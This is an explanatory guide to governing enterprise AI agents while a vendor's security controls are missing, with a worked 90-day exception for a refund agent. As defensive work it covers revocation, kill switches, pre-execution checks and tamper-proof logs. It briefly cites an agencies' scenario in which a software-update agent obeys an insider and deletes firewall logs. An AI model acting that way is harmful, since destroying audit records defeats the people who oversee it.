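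FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, has long had a procedure for weaknesses that only a supplier can fix. The cloud provider records the weakness in its remediation plan as a vendor dependency, checks with the supplier for news at least monthly, and records the date of the last check. FedRAMP has been overhauling its processes since 2025, but the monthly check is easy to copy and stops people from forgetting the problem. But it doesn't bind the supplier, so a provider could follow the procedure for years without getting a fix. American inspectors general also regularly report that government agencies have overdue remediation plans, so a recorded date needs a consequence for missing it.

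There is little public evidence on how often AI vendors meet their promised dates for security features, partly because they publish few such dates. In its platform release notes, Anthropic generally announces a new feature on the day it becomes available, but tends to announce removals in advance, with a date. At the end of September 2026, for example, it said it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Announced dates can change, as when Anthropic cancelled a price increase three weeks before it was due.

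The customer can also ask when the vendor will withdraw the old method. A vendor that plans to switch off shared keys for everyone needs to have the replacement ready first, so a public retirement date is some evidence that its schedule is serious. If the vendor plans to support both methods indefinitely, the customer has to set its own deadline for leaving the old one.

### Promising a control before the standards exist

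Vendors can fairly say that standards for agent identity are unfinished. In August 2026, the agent authentication proposal that OpenAI cites was an individual Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless updated. Publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed the draft or ever will.

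NIST, the US standards agency, was also at an early stage. OpenAI cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary of responses to a request for information about agent security. Gathering these responses is still far from publishing a specification that vendors could build to and auditors could test against.

A vendor can't responsibly promise that its product will comply with a final agent identity standard next June while the standard is still a draft. If the vendor builds to the current draft, it may have to change the product when the draft changes. A credential that works with one vendor's gateway may also fail with another's, which matters to a customer that wants agents from several companies to use the same systems.

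But none of this prevents a vendor from giving each agent a separate login that the customer can limit and revoke. OpenAI already recommends workload identity federation where a product supports it. With this method, a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key. Anthropic's tools for managing service accounts and workload identity federation left beta in September 2026. These features restore much of what a customer loses with a shared account, though they don't solve every identity problem.

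The commitment should therefore describe what the control does and let the vendor choose the protocol. The invoice company's acceptance test, in which one agent stops and the others continue, works with any protocol. If compatibility matters, the customer can also require the vendor to support a relevant standard within, say, 12 months of its publication. This second deadline applies only if a standard is published, so it can't replace the deadline for the control itself.

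### Finding everything that uses the old key

Once the vendor delivers, the customer still has to migrate, starting by finding every program that uses the shared key. A week of logs isn't enough, because some programs run only at the end of a month or quarter. The customer should also search files, scripts and automation tools for forgotten copies, like the token that the agent found at PocketOS.

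If other programs share the key, they need new credentials too. Otherwise the old key may stay active for them after the agent gets its own login, and anyone who finds that key can still do whatever it allows.

The new credential should start with the permissions the agent's current job requires. Copying the old account's permissions is quicker but would keep the excessive access.

### Running the old and new arrangements side by side

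Running the old and new arrangements in parallel lets the customer compare them before it depends on the new one. Morgan Lewis describes a "shadow mode" in which an agent works alongside the existing process without influencing live decisions. The invoice company could send the same invoices through both arrangements but let only the old one write to the accounts. If both could write, the company might pay suppliers twice.

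The customer should investigate every difference between the old and new arrangements. The new one may reject a valid invoice because its permissions are too narrow, or the old one may have been reading records that the job never required. The trial should include at least one month-end.

New controls can break existing settings. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic extended the network restrictions in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, to the agents' web search and web fetch tools. If a customer had allowed one of these tools to use a website that wasn't on the customer's general network list, new sessions would fail with an error until someone corrected the lists. The restriction was an improvement, but it could disrupt work at a company that didn't know about it in advance.

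Old and new logs can also run in parallel. Anthropic says customers can keep the event stream they set up for Cowork while they use the new transcripts. The transcripts contain more of what tools returned, but only the stream includes some details of the user's device. A customer that switched off the stream as soon as the transcripts arrived could lose information an investigator needs.

### Proving that the new control blocks something

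Shadow mode only shows that ordinary work still gets done, so the customer also has to test whether the control refuses forbidden actions. For example, the invoice company could ask the agent to pay a fake supplier that isn't on the approved list, with the payment system set to discard the request if the control lets it through.

The company should repeat the attempt through every way of starting the agent, then again with the checking service switched off. The action should fail each time, and the log should record a blocked attempt under the right agent's name. It also needs to try a permitted payment, because a check that blocks everything would pass all the other tests.

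If the vendor supplied only per-agent credentials, an unapproved payment may still succeed because the credential allows payments in general. A successful payment would show that the company still lacks pre-execution enforcement and must keep its substitutes for it.

### Revoking the old key

The company can then switch a few users to the new arrangement, and then everyone else. When nothing legitimate appears to be using the old key, the company should disable it before deleting it, if the system allows this. A forgotten program, such as one that produces a quarterly report, may then fail, and staff can give it its own new credential. They should re-enable the old key only as a last resort, with a time limit of hours.

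Somebody must then try the old key to confirm that it fails, and check that any tokens created with it no longer work and any jobs started with it have stopped.

Vendors often leave it to the customer to retire the old method. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic introduced keys for its developer platform that act as a particular person or service account and stop working when the customer removes that account from the organisation. It still supports the older workspace keys as a legacy option, so a customer that creates new keys without retiring the old ones will have both.

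### Lifting the temporary limits

The customer should lift its temporary limits one at a time, and only those that the new control makes unnecessary.

| Temporary measure | Evidence needed before lifting it |
|---|---|
| Matching two logs by hand | Staff can trace a sample of actions to the agent, the task and the person who started it |
| Running the agent only when staff are available to shut down the shared account | A test revocation stops this agent and nothing else |
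| Draft-only access | The new credential refuses every action outside its list |
| Human approval of every payment | The pre-execution check blocks forbidden payments by every route, including when the checking service fails |

If the invoice company removes several limits on the same day and errors increase, it won't know which limit had been preventing them. A week or two between changes is usually enough for routine work, although rare tasks need longer. The company should keep any limit that is almost no burden, such as a cap well above its largest normal invoice, because the vendor's new check will sometimes fail.

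## Who should accept the risk, and when should the answer be no?

While a customer waits for the vendor to deliver the missing control, someone has to decide whether the customer can accept the remaining risk. IMDA tells organisations to expect some residual risk, however carefully they choose the task and limit the agent, and to judge whether it is tolerable. It sets no threshold, so the decision depends a good deal on who makes it.

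### Who may accept the risk

Anthropic describes accepting risk as a deliberate act by people with the authority to do it. An engineer who knowingly launches an agent without a required control hasn't accepted the risk on the company's behalf, and neither has a committee that discussed the problem without deciding whether to accept the risk.

The team that wants the agent shouldn't decide whether to accept the risk. In the invented refund example, the support director has targets for answering tickets and will get the credit if the agent clears the backlog. Bad refunds come out of the company's revenue, and a data leak harms customers who had no say. Even a careful director could get this wrong, because people tend to accept a risk when they get the benefit and others bear most of the loss.

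The security team is a poor choice for the opposite reason. People blame it for incidents but rarely thank it when an agent answers tickets quickly, so it will tend to refuse too often. It should assess the substitutes and report what it found. If it also designed them, someone else should test them.

The approver should therefore be someone who answers for both the benefit and the loss. For the refund agent, this could be the finance director, with the head of privacy approving the use of personal data. Most companies already limit the size of the contracts each manager can sign, and the same limits can apply here. A manager who can sign contracts of up to $50,000 shouldn't accept an exposure of $150,000.

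The owner of an AI use case can run an agent responsibly every day without also deciding whether a missing control matters, even if the requesting team knows the work best. In PwC Singapore's case study for IMDA, each owner is accountable for responsible use and for arranging human oversight, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the application watches for model changes.

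The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a fuller division of responsibility for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which have to allocate risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies that only buy an agent can use the same division, though the code wasn't written for them. The support director would own the refund risk from day to day, security would support and monitor, internal audit would check that the controls work, and the finance director would oversee the arrangement and accept or reject the remaining risk. In a small company, the founder may do most of this alone, but can still ask a board member or an outside accountant to read the exception before signing it.

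An approver cannot accept a loss that would fall on someone else. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the first customer has the same legal rights whether or not the finance director accepted the risk.

### What the exception record contains

An approver should be able to read the record in a few minutes, and an investigator should still understand it a year later. It needs these fields:

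- the missing control, as the company's own rule words it, and what the vendor supplies instead
- the affected jobs: attribution, limitation, revocation, containment or checking each call
- each substitute, with the date and result of its last test and the name of the tester
- the agent's scope, in figures where possible
- the remaining risk, with both the expected loss and the worst case
- the owner and the approvers, by name, and any objection from an adviser
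- the vendor's date and the acceptance test
- the expiry date and what happens on it
- the events that reopen the decision

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP wants them to name a reviewer, state the reviewer's authority and the event that makes the reviewer step in, set an escalation route, and record what happens when the system misbehaves. "The security team" is therefore not a good entry in any of these fields, because it doesn't name a person.

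At least four kinds of event should reopen the decision: a model change, a new tool or wider permission, a missed vendor milestone, and an incident. A model change counts even if everything else stays the same, as Anthropic found with its incident-response agent. Vendors don't always announce model changes, so the company can run the same 50 test tickets every week and investigate if the answers shift.

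Anthropic also warns that quarterly reviews of a risk register can't keep up with agents, and suggests automating some of the work. Software can easily raise an alert when an agent gains a tool or an exception is about to expire. The approver should still decide whether to accept the risk, but someone on duty needs the power to narrow the agent's scope without waiting for a meeting.

The agent's permission should lapse on the expiry date, because an exception that continues until somebody objects is another control that fails open.

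### What outside rules require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its most detailed duties for customers don't apply yet and will probably never apply to an ordinary refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these duties for organisations that deploy "high-risk" AI systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

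The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

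The listed uses fall in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. They include sifting job applications but not small retail refunds. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission takes the view that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. A company therefore can't take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk category by having a person approve its choices. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change the category either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a whole.

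A customer can take on the heavier duties of a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general tool to create an agent for sifting CVs. Under the amended act, the original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, and disclose known failure modes. But the vendor has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores this exclusion could end up with a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

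If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether a new underlying model would count as a significant change, so a private company shouldn't plan on staying exempt.

The act makes one allowance for gaps on the vendor's side. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. They must still monitor the system, which is difficult if the vendor doesn't share its logs.

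Parts of the act already apply to systems that aren't high-risk. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, says the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the other delays. EU data protection law also applies to what an agent does with personal data.

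Financial companies in the EU have less freedom to accept the risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses since 17 January 2025. Its rules on technology suppliers would normally cover the vendor of a hosted agent. Article 28, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, makes these businesses fully responsible "at all times" for their legal obligations when they use such suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must provide an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the customer leaves. A bank that can't switch off its agent without halting payments therefore has to deal with the contract as well as the technical problem.

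American bank regulators take a similar position in non-binding guidance. In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023, three agencies state that using a third party doesn't diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and comply with the law. RegAlert's *SR 23-4* describes the guidance as a set of principles that imposes no new requirements. When a bank can't get all the information it wants about a supplier, the regulators advise it to document what is missing and understand the resulting risk. The bank can then look for other evidence, add controls or monitoring, or consider another supplier. This advice fits a vendor that claims to have a control but won't show proof.

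Singapore's framework is voluntary. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for their agents' actions. If a contract leaves gaps in security, performance or data protection, IMDA advises the organisation to reassess whether the deployment fits its risk tolerance.

| Rules | Binding on | Does a vendor's gap excuse the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Deployers of those systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, except for logs outside the customer's control |
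| DORA | EU financial businesses, since January 2025 | No |
| US interagency guidance | Nobody directly; the laws behind it bind banks | No |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | No; the deployer remains accountable |

### Does refusing an agent make things worse?

Jason Clinton, deputy security chief at Anthropic, warns that refusals push staff towards unapproved tools and that a company waiting for zero risk will wait forever. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put containment ahead of efficiency.

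Clinton and the agencies disagree less than it seems. Clinton also warns that approving agents without controls leads to incidents, and that a company's first serious incident will set back its whole AI programme. The agencies recommend adopting agents gradually rather than avoiding them. They differ over what to do when a useful agent lacks a control. Clinton wants the review to find conditions under which the company would approve the agent, while the agencies would keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work in any case.

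Clinton gives no figures, and the evidence that employees build agents without the security team's knowledge doesn't show that refusals made them do it. A company that approves agents freely may also have many unapproved ones, because its staff get used to building them. A useful study would count the AI services that staff connect to before and after a refusal, and compare the change with that in similar teams whose requests were approved.

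A simple calculation can still test whether the claim is plausible. Suppose an unmonitored tool does three times as much expected harm as an approved agent doing the same work. Suppose also that approval would stop all unmonitored use, an assumption that favors Clinton's argument. Refusal then increases total harm only if more than a third of the work moves to unmonitored tools. If those tools are ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to a tenth. Shifts of either size could happen in a real company, so the argument is worth considering, but it isn't enough on its own to decide a case.

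The answer also depends on what staff can do on their own. They can draft replies with a personal chatbot account, so a ban on drafting would be hard to enforce and might well backfire. Issuing refunds requires a login to the payment system, which the company controls. An employee with that login could let a browser agent use it, so the refund caps should apply to staff accounts as well. With those caps in place, refusing to let an agent issue large refunds is unlikely to lead to staff secretly using one to do so.

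The agencies' position also has weaknesses. They don't estimate the harm delay would cause, and a company that turns down an agent still has customers waiting for refunds and tired employees who make mistakes. An agent whose worst single error costs $100 needs less caution than one that can shut down a power station. But the agencies are right when the worst outcome is severe and permanent, because no amount of saved staff time makes up for it.

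A company can often refuse an agent one power and approve the rest. Dayos, an automation company that took part in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes. Dayos sells the platform it used, so its account is also an advertisement, but it still judged some work unsuitable for its agent.

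Clinton's argument is therefore a good reason to offer staff a useful alternative when refusing a request. For example, if the refund agent can't have payment access, the support team should get a drafting tool the same week.

### When the answer should be no

A customer should refuse to let an agent do a particular kind of work in any of these cases:

- the agent could cause serious, irreversible harm, and nothing outside the model can block the action
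- the customer can't stop the agent or revoke its access
- nobody can reconstruct what the agent did
- the customer has already extended the exception once, and the vendor has missed the new date too

These conditions are a proposal, and no published study compares companies that follow them with companies that don't.

The customer should refuse a risk of irreversible harm when nothing outside the agent can block it, because the other measures can't be relied on to prevent it. Logs help only afterwards, supervisors are usually too slow, and prompt instructions depend on the model they are supposed to restrain. A human approval step that the agent can't bypass does count as an outside block. Even when the benefit is large, nobody has the failure records to show that the harm is very unlikely. The customer can usually remove the one dangerous power and keep most of the benefit, so refusing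 often means giving up little.

The customer can't limit its losses without a way to stop the agent. A cap of $12,000 a day is tolerable only if somebody can end the problem after a day or two. Anthropic's Cowork is a good example. One switch disables the agent's connectors for every user, including in sessions already running, and administrators can withdraw access from one group at a time. A shared account that nobody dares to disable during working hours doesn't meet this condition, even if it has an off switch. The customer should test the switch on a normal weekday before signing anything.

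The agencies use a hypothetical case to show why a usable record matters. Several agents approve a payment together, the result is wrong, and the logs are so fragmented that nobody can find the cause, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. A record is also usable only if the agent can't alter it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

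With a poor record, the customer also can't tell whether the substitutes worked during a trial, so it has no evidence to support an extension. An assistant that answers general questions and has no access to company systems can be an exception, because there is little to reconstruct.

Refusing a second extension is the most debatable of the four. Even the card industry postponed a deadline by two years, and the daily risk on day 91 may be no higher than on day 90. But if the customer is willing to run the agent this way for years, it should change its rule and approve the substitute as a permanent control. Permanent approval needs stronger evidence than a 90-day exception does, and repeated extensions let people avoid producing that evidence.

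### Another vendor or ordinary software

A customer that refuses the agent can look for another vendor that has the control. It should run its acceptance test on the new product before signing, because many agents have similar gaps. Switching vendors costs money and brings new connections, permissions and mistakes, so it makes more sense for an agent the customer expects to use for years.

Ordinary software is often the better choice. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do. For example, a short program can refund an order that cost under $80, hasn't already been refunded, and is recorded as lost by the courier. It will do the same thing every time, whatever a customer writes.

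The program can't understand a long complaint about a jacket that arrived in the wrong shade of blue. The refund company could let the agent read the complaint and fill in a form, then have fixed rules or a person decide on the refund. OCBC, a Singapore bank, divides work in a similar way. Its agents extract information from financial documents and draft memos on the source of a client's wealth, but they make no credit, onboarding or risk decisions.

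### A 90-day exception for the refund agent

The refund company can now write its exception. The agent has its own account and can only request refunds through a queue, where the company's software checks each request before paying it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing controls | The vendor has no per-agent credential and no check that can block an action before it runs |
| Affected jobs | Tracing an action to the task and person behind it; blocking a bad reply or refund |
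| Substitutes | Separate account; refund queue that fails closed; lookup that returns only the record of the customer who opened the ticket |
| Proof | Before launch, security tried a $101 refund, a refund to a different card, another customer's record and a revoked key. All four failed. Security repeats the tests weekly |
| Scope | Logged-in customers; refunds of up to $100 to the original card, 120 a day and $150,000 in any 30 days; replies only to the address on the account; no memory between tickets |
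| Human approval | Refunds above $80, any that conflict with the records, and a random sample of the others |
| Remaining risk | About $3,000 in wrong refunds over 90 days; at worst $150,000 in 30 days; wrong or misleading replies |
| Owner and approvers | The support director owns the risk. The finance director accepts the financial risk and the head of privacy the data risk. Security advises |
| Vendor dates | Test version by day 45, release by day 75, acceptance tests passed by day 90 |
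| Expiry | At the end of day 90, the agent loses permission to send replies and request refunds, and can only write drafts |
| Reopening events | Model change; new tool or permission; missed vendor date; data leak; any refund that bypasses the queue; reviewers missing more than half of the planted errors |

The $3,000 estimate uses the same assumed error and catch rates as the earlier review calculation. The finance director should look at both the $3,000 and the $150,000 figures. Most companies would accept $3,000 without much thought, but $150,000 is a good reason to have someone compare refunds with the usual pattern every week.

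The queue checks every refund before payment, but nothing checks the wording of the agent's replies before they are sent. The head of privacy can reasonably accept the privacy risk because the agent sees only the record of the customer it is answering, though it could still promise that customer a $500 credit.

### Day 90

Suppose the vendor delivers per-agent credentials on day 70. The company tests them by revoking one agent's credential. That agent stops and the others keep working, so the credentials pass. The vendor then misses the day 75 release date for its pre-execution check and asks for six more weeks.

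The approvers reconsider the exception after the missed date. With 15 days left, they let it run, but they ask security for the test results and tell the support director to find staff for day 91. The fallback would take ten hours of work a day, or about one and a quarter people, at one minute for each of 400 draft replies and two for each of 100 refunds. The company should have worked this out before launch, because managers who don't have the staff for the fallback will feel they have to extend the exception.

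On day 90 the check still isn't ready, and the permissions lapse that night. The approvers meet the next morning. Every refund has gone through the queue, and samples checked after payment showed an error rate close to one in 100. After the vendor changed the model on day 52, the agent wrote only drafts for two days while security repeated its tests.

The approvers should treat refunds and replies separately. For refunds, the company's own queue already replaces the missing check and doesn't depend on the vendor. They can approve the queue as a permanent compensating control, with a review every six months and after any relevant change, and let the agent request refunds again.

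That isn't true of replies. One extension is defensible because none of the refusal conditions applies yet: the effects of a misleading message can usually be reversed, and the company can stop the agent. The approvers give the vendor 45 more days, until day 135, and require it to show the check blocking a test reply in the company's account by day 110. In the meantime, the agent may send only standard replies in which the company's systems fill in the names, dates and amounts. If these cover 250 of the 400 daily tickets, staff have to check the other 150, which takes two and a half hours a day. The support director also starts a trial of another product.

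If a refund had bypassed the queue, the company would instead have had to stop the agent's refunds the same day, find the other route and close it, even if the vendor had been about to deliver the control.

If day 135 passes without a working check, the approvers shouldn't extend again. The agent can keep the refund queue and the standard replies, because neither depends on the missing control. Staff or the other vendor's product should handle everything else, and the company should use any right it negotiated to leave the contract.
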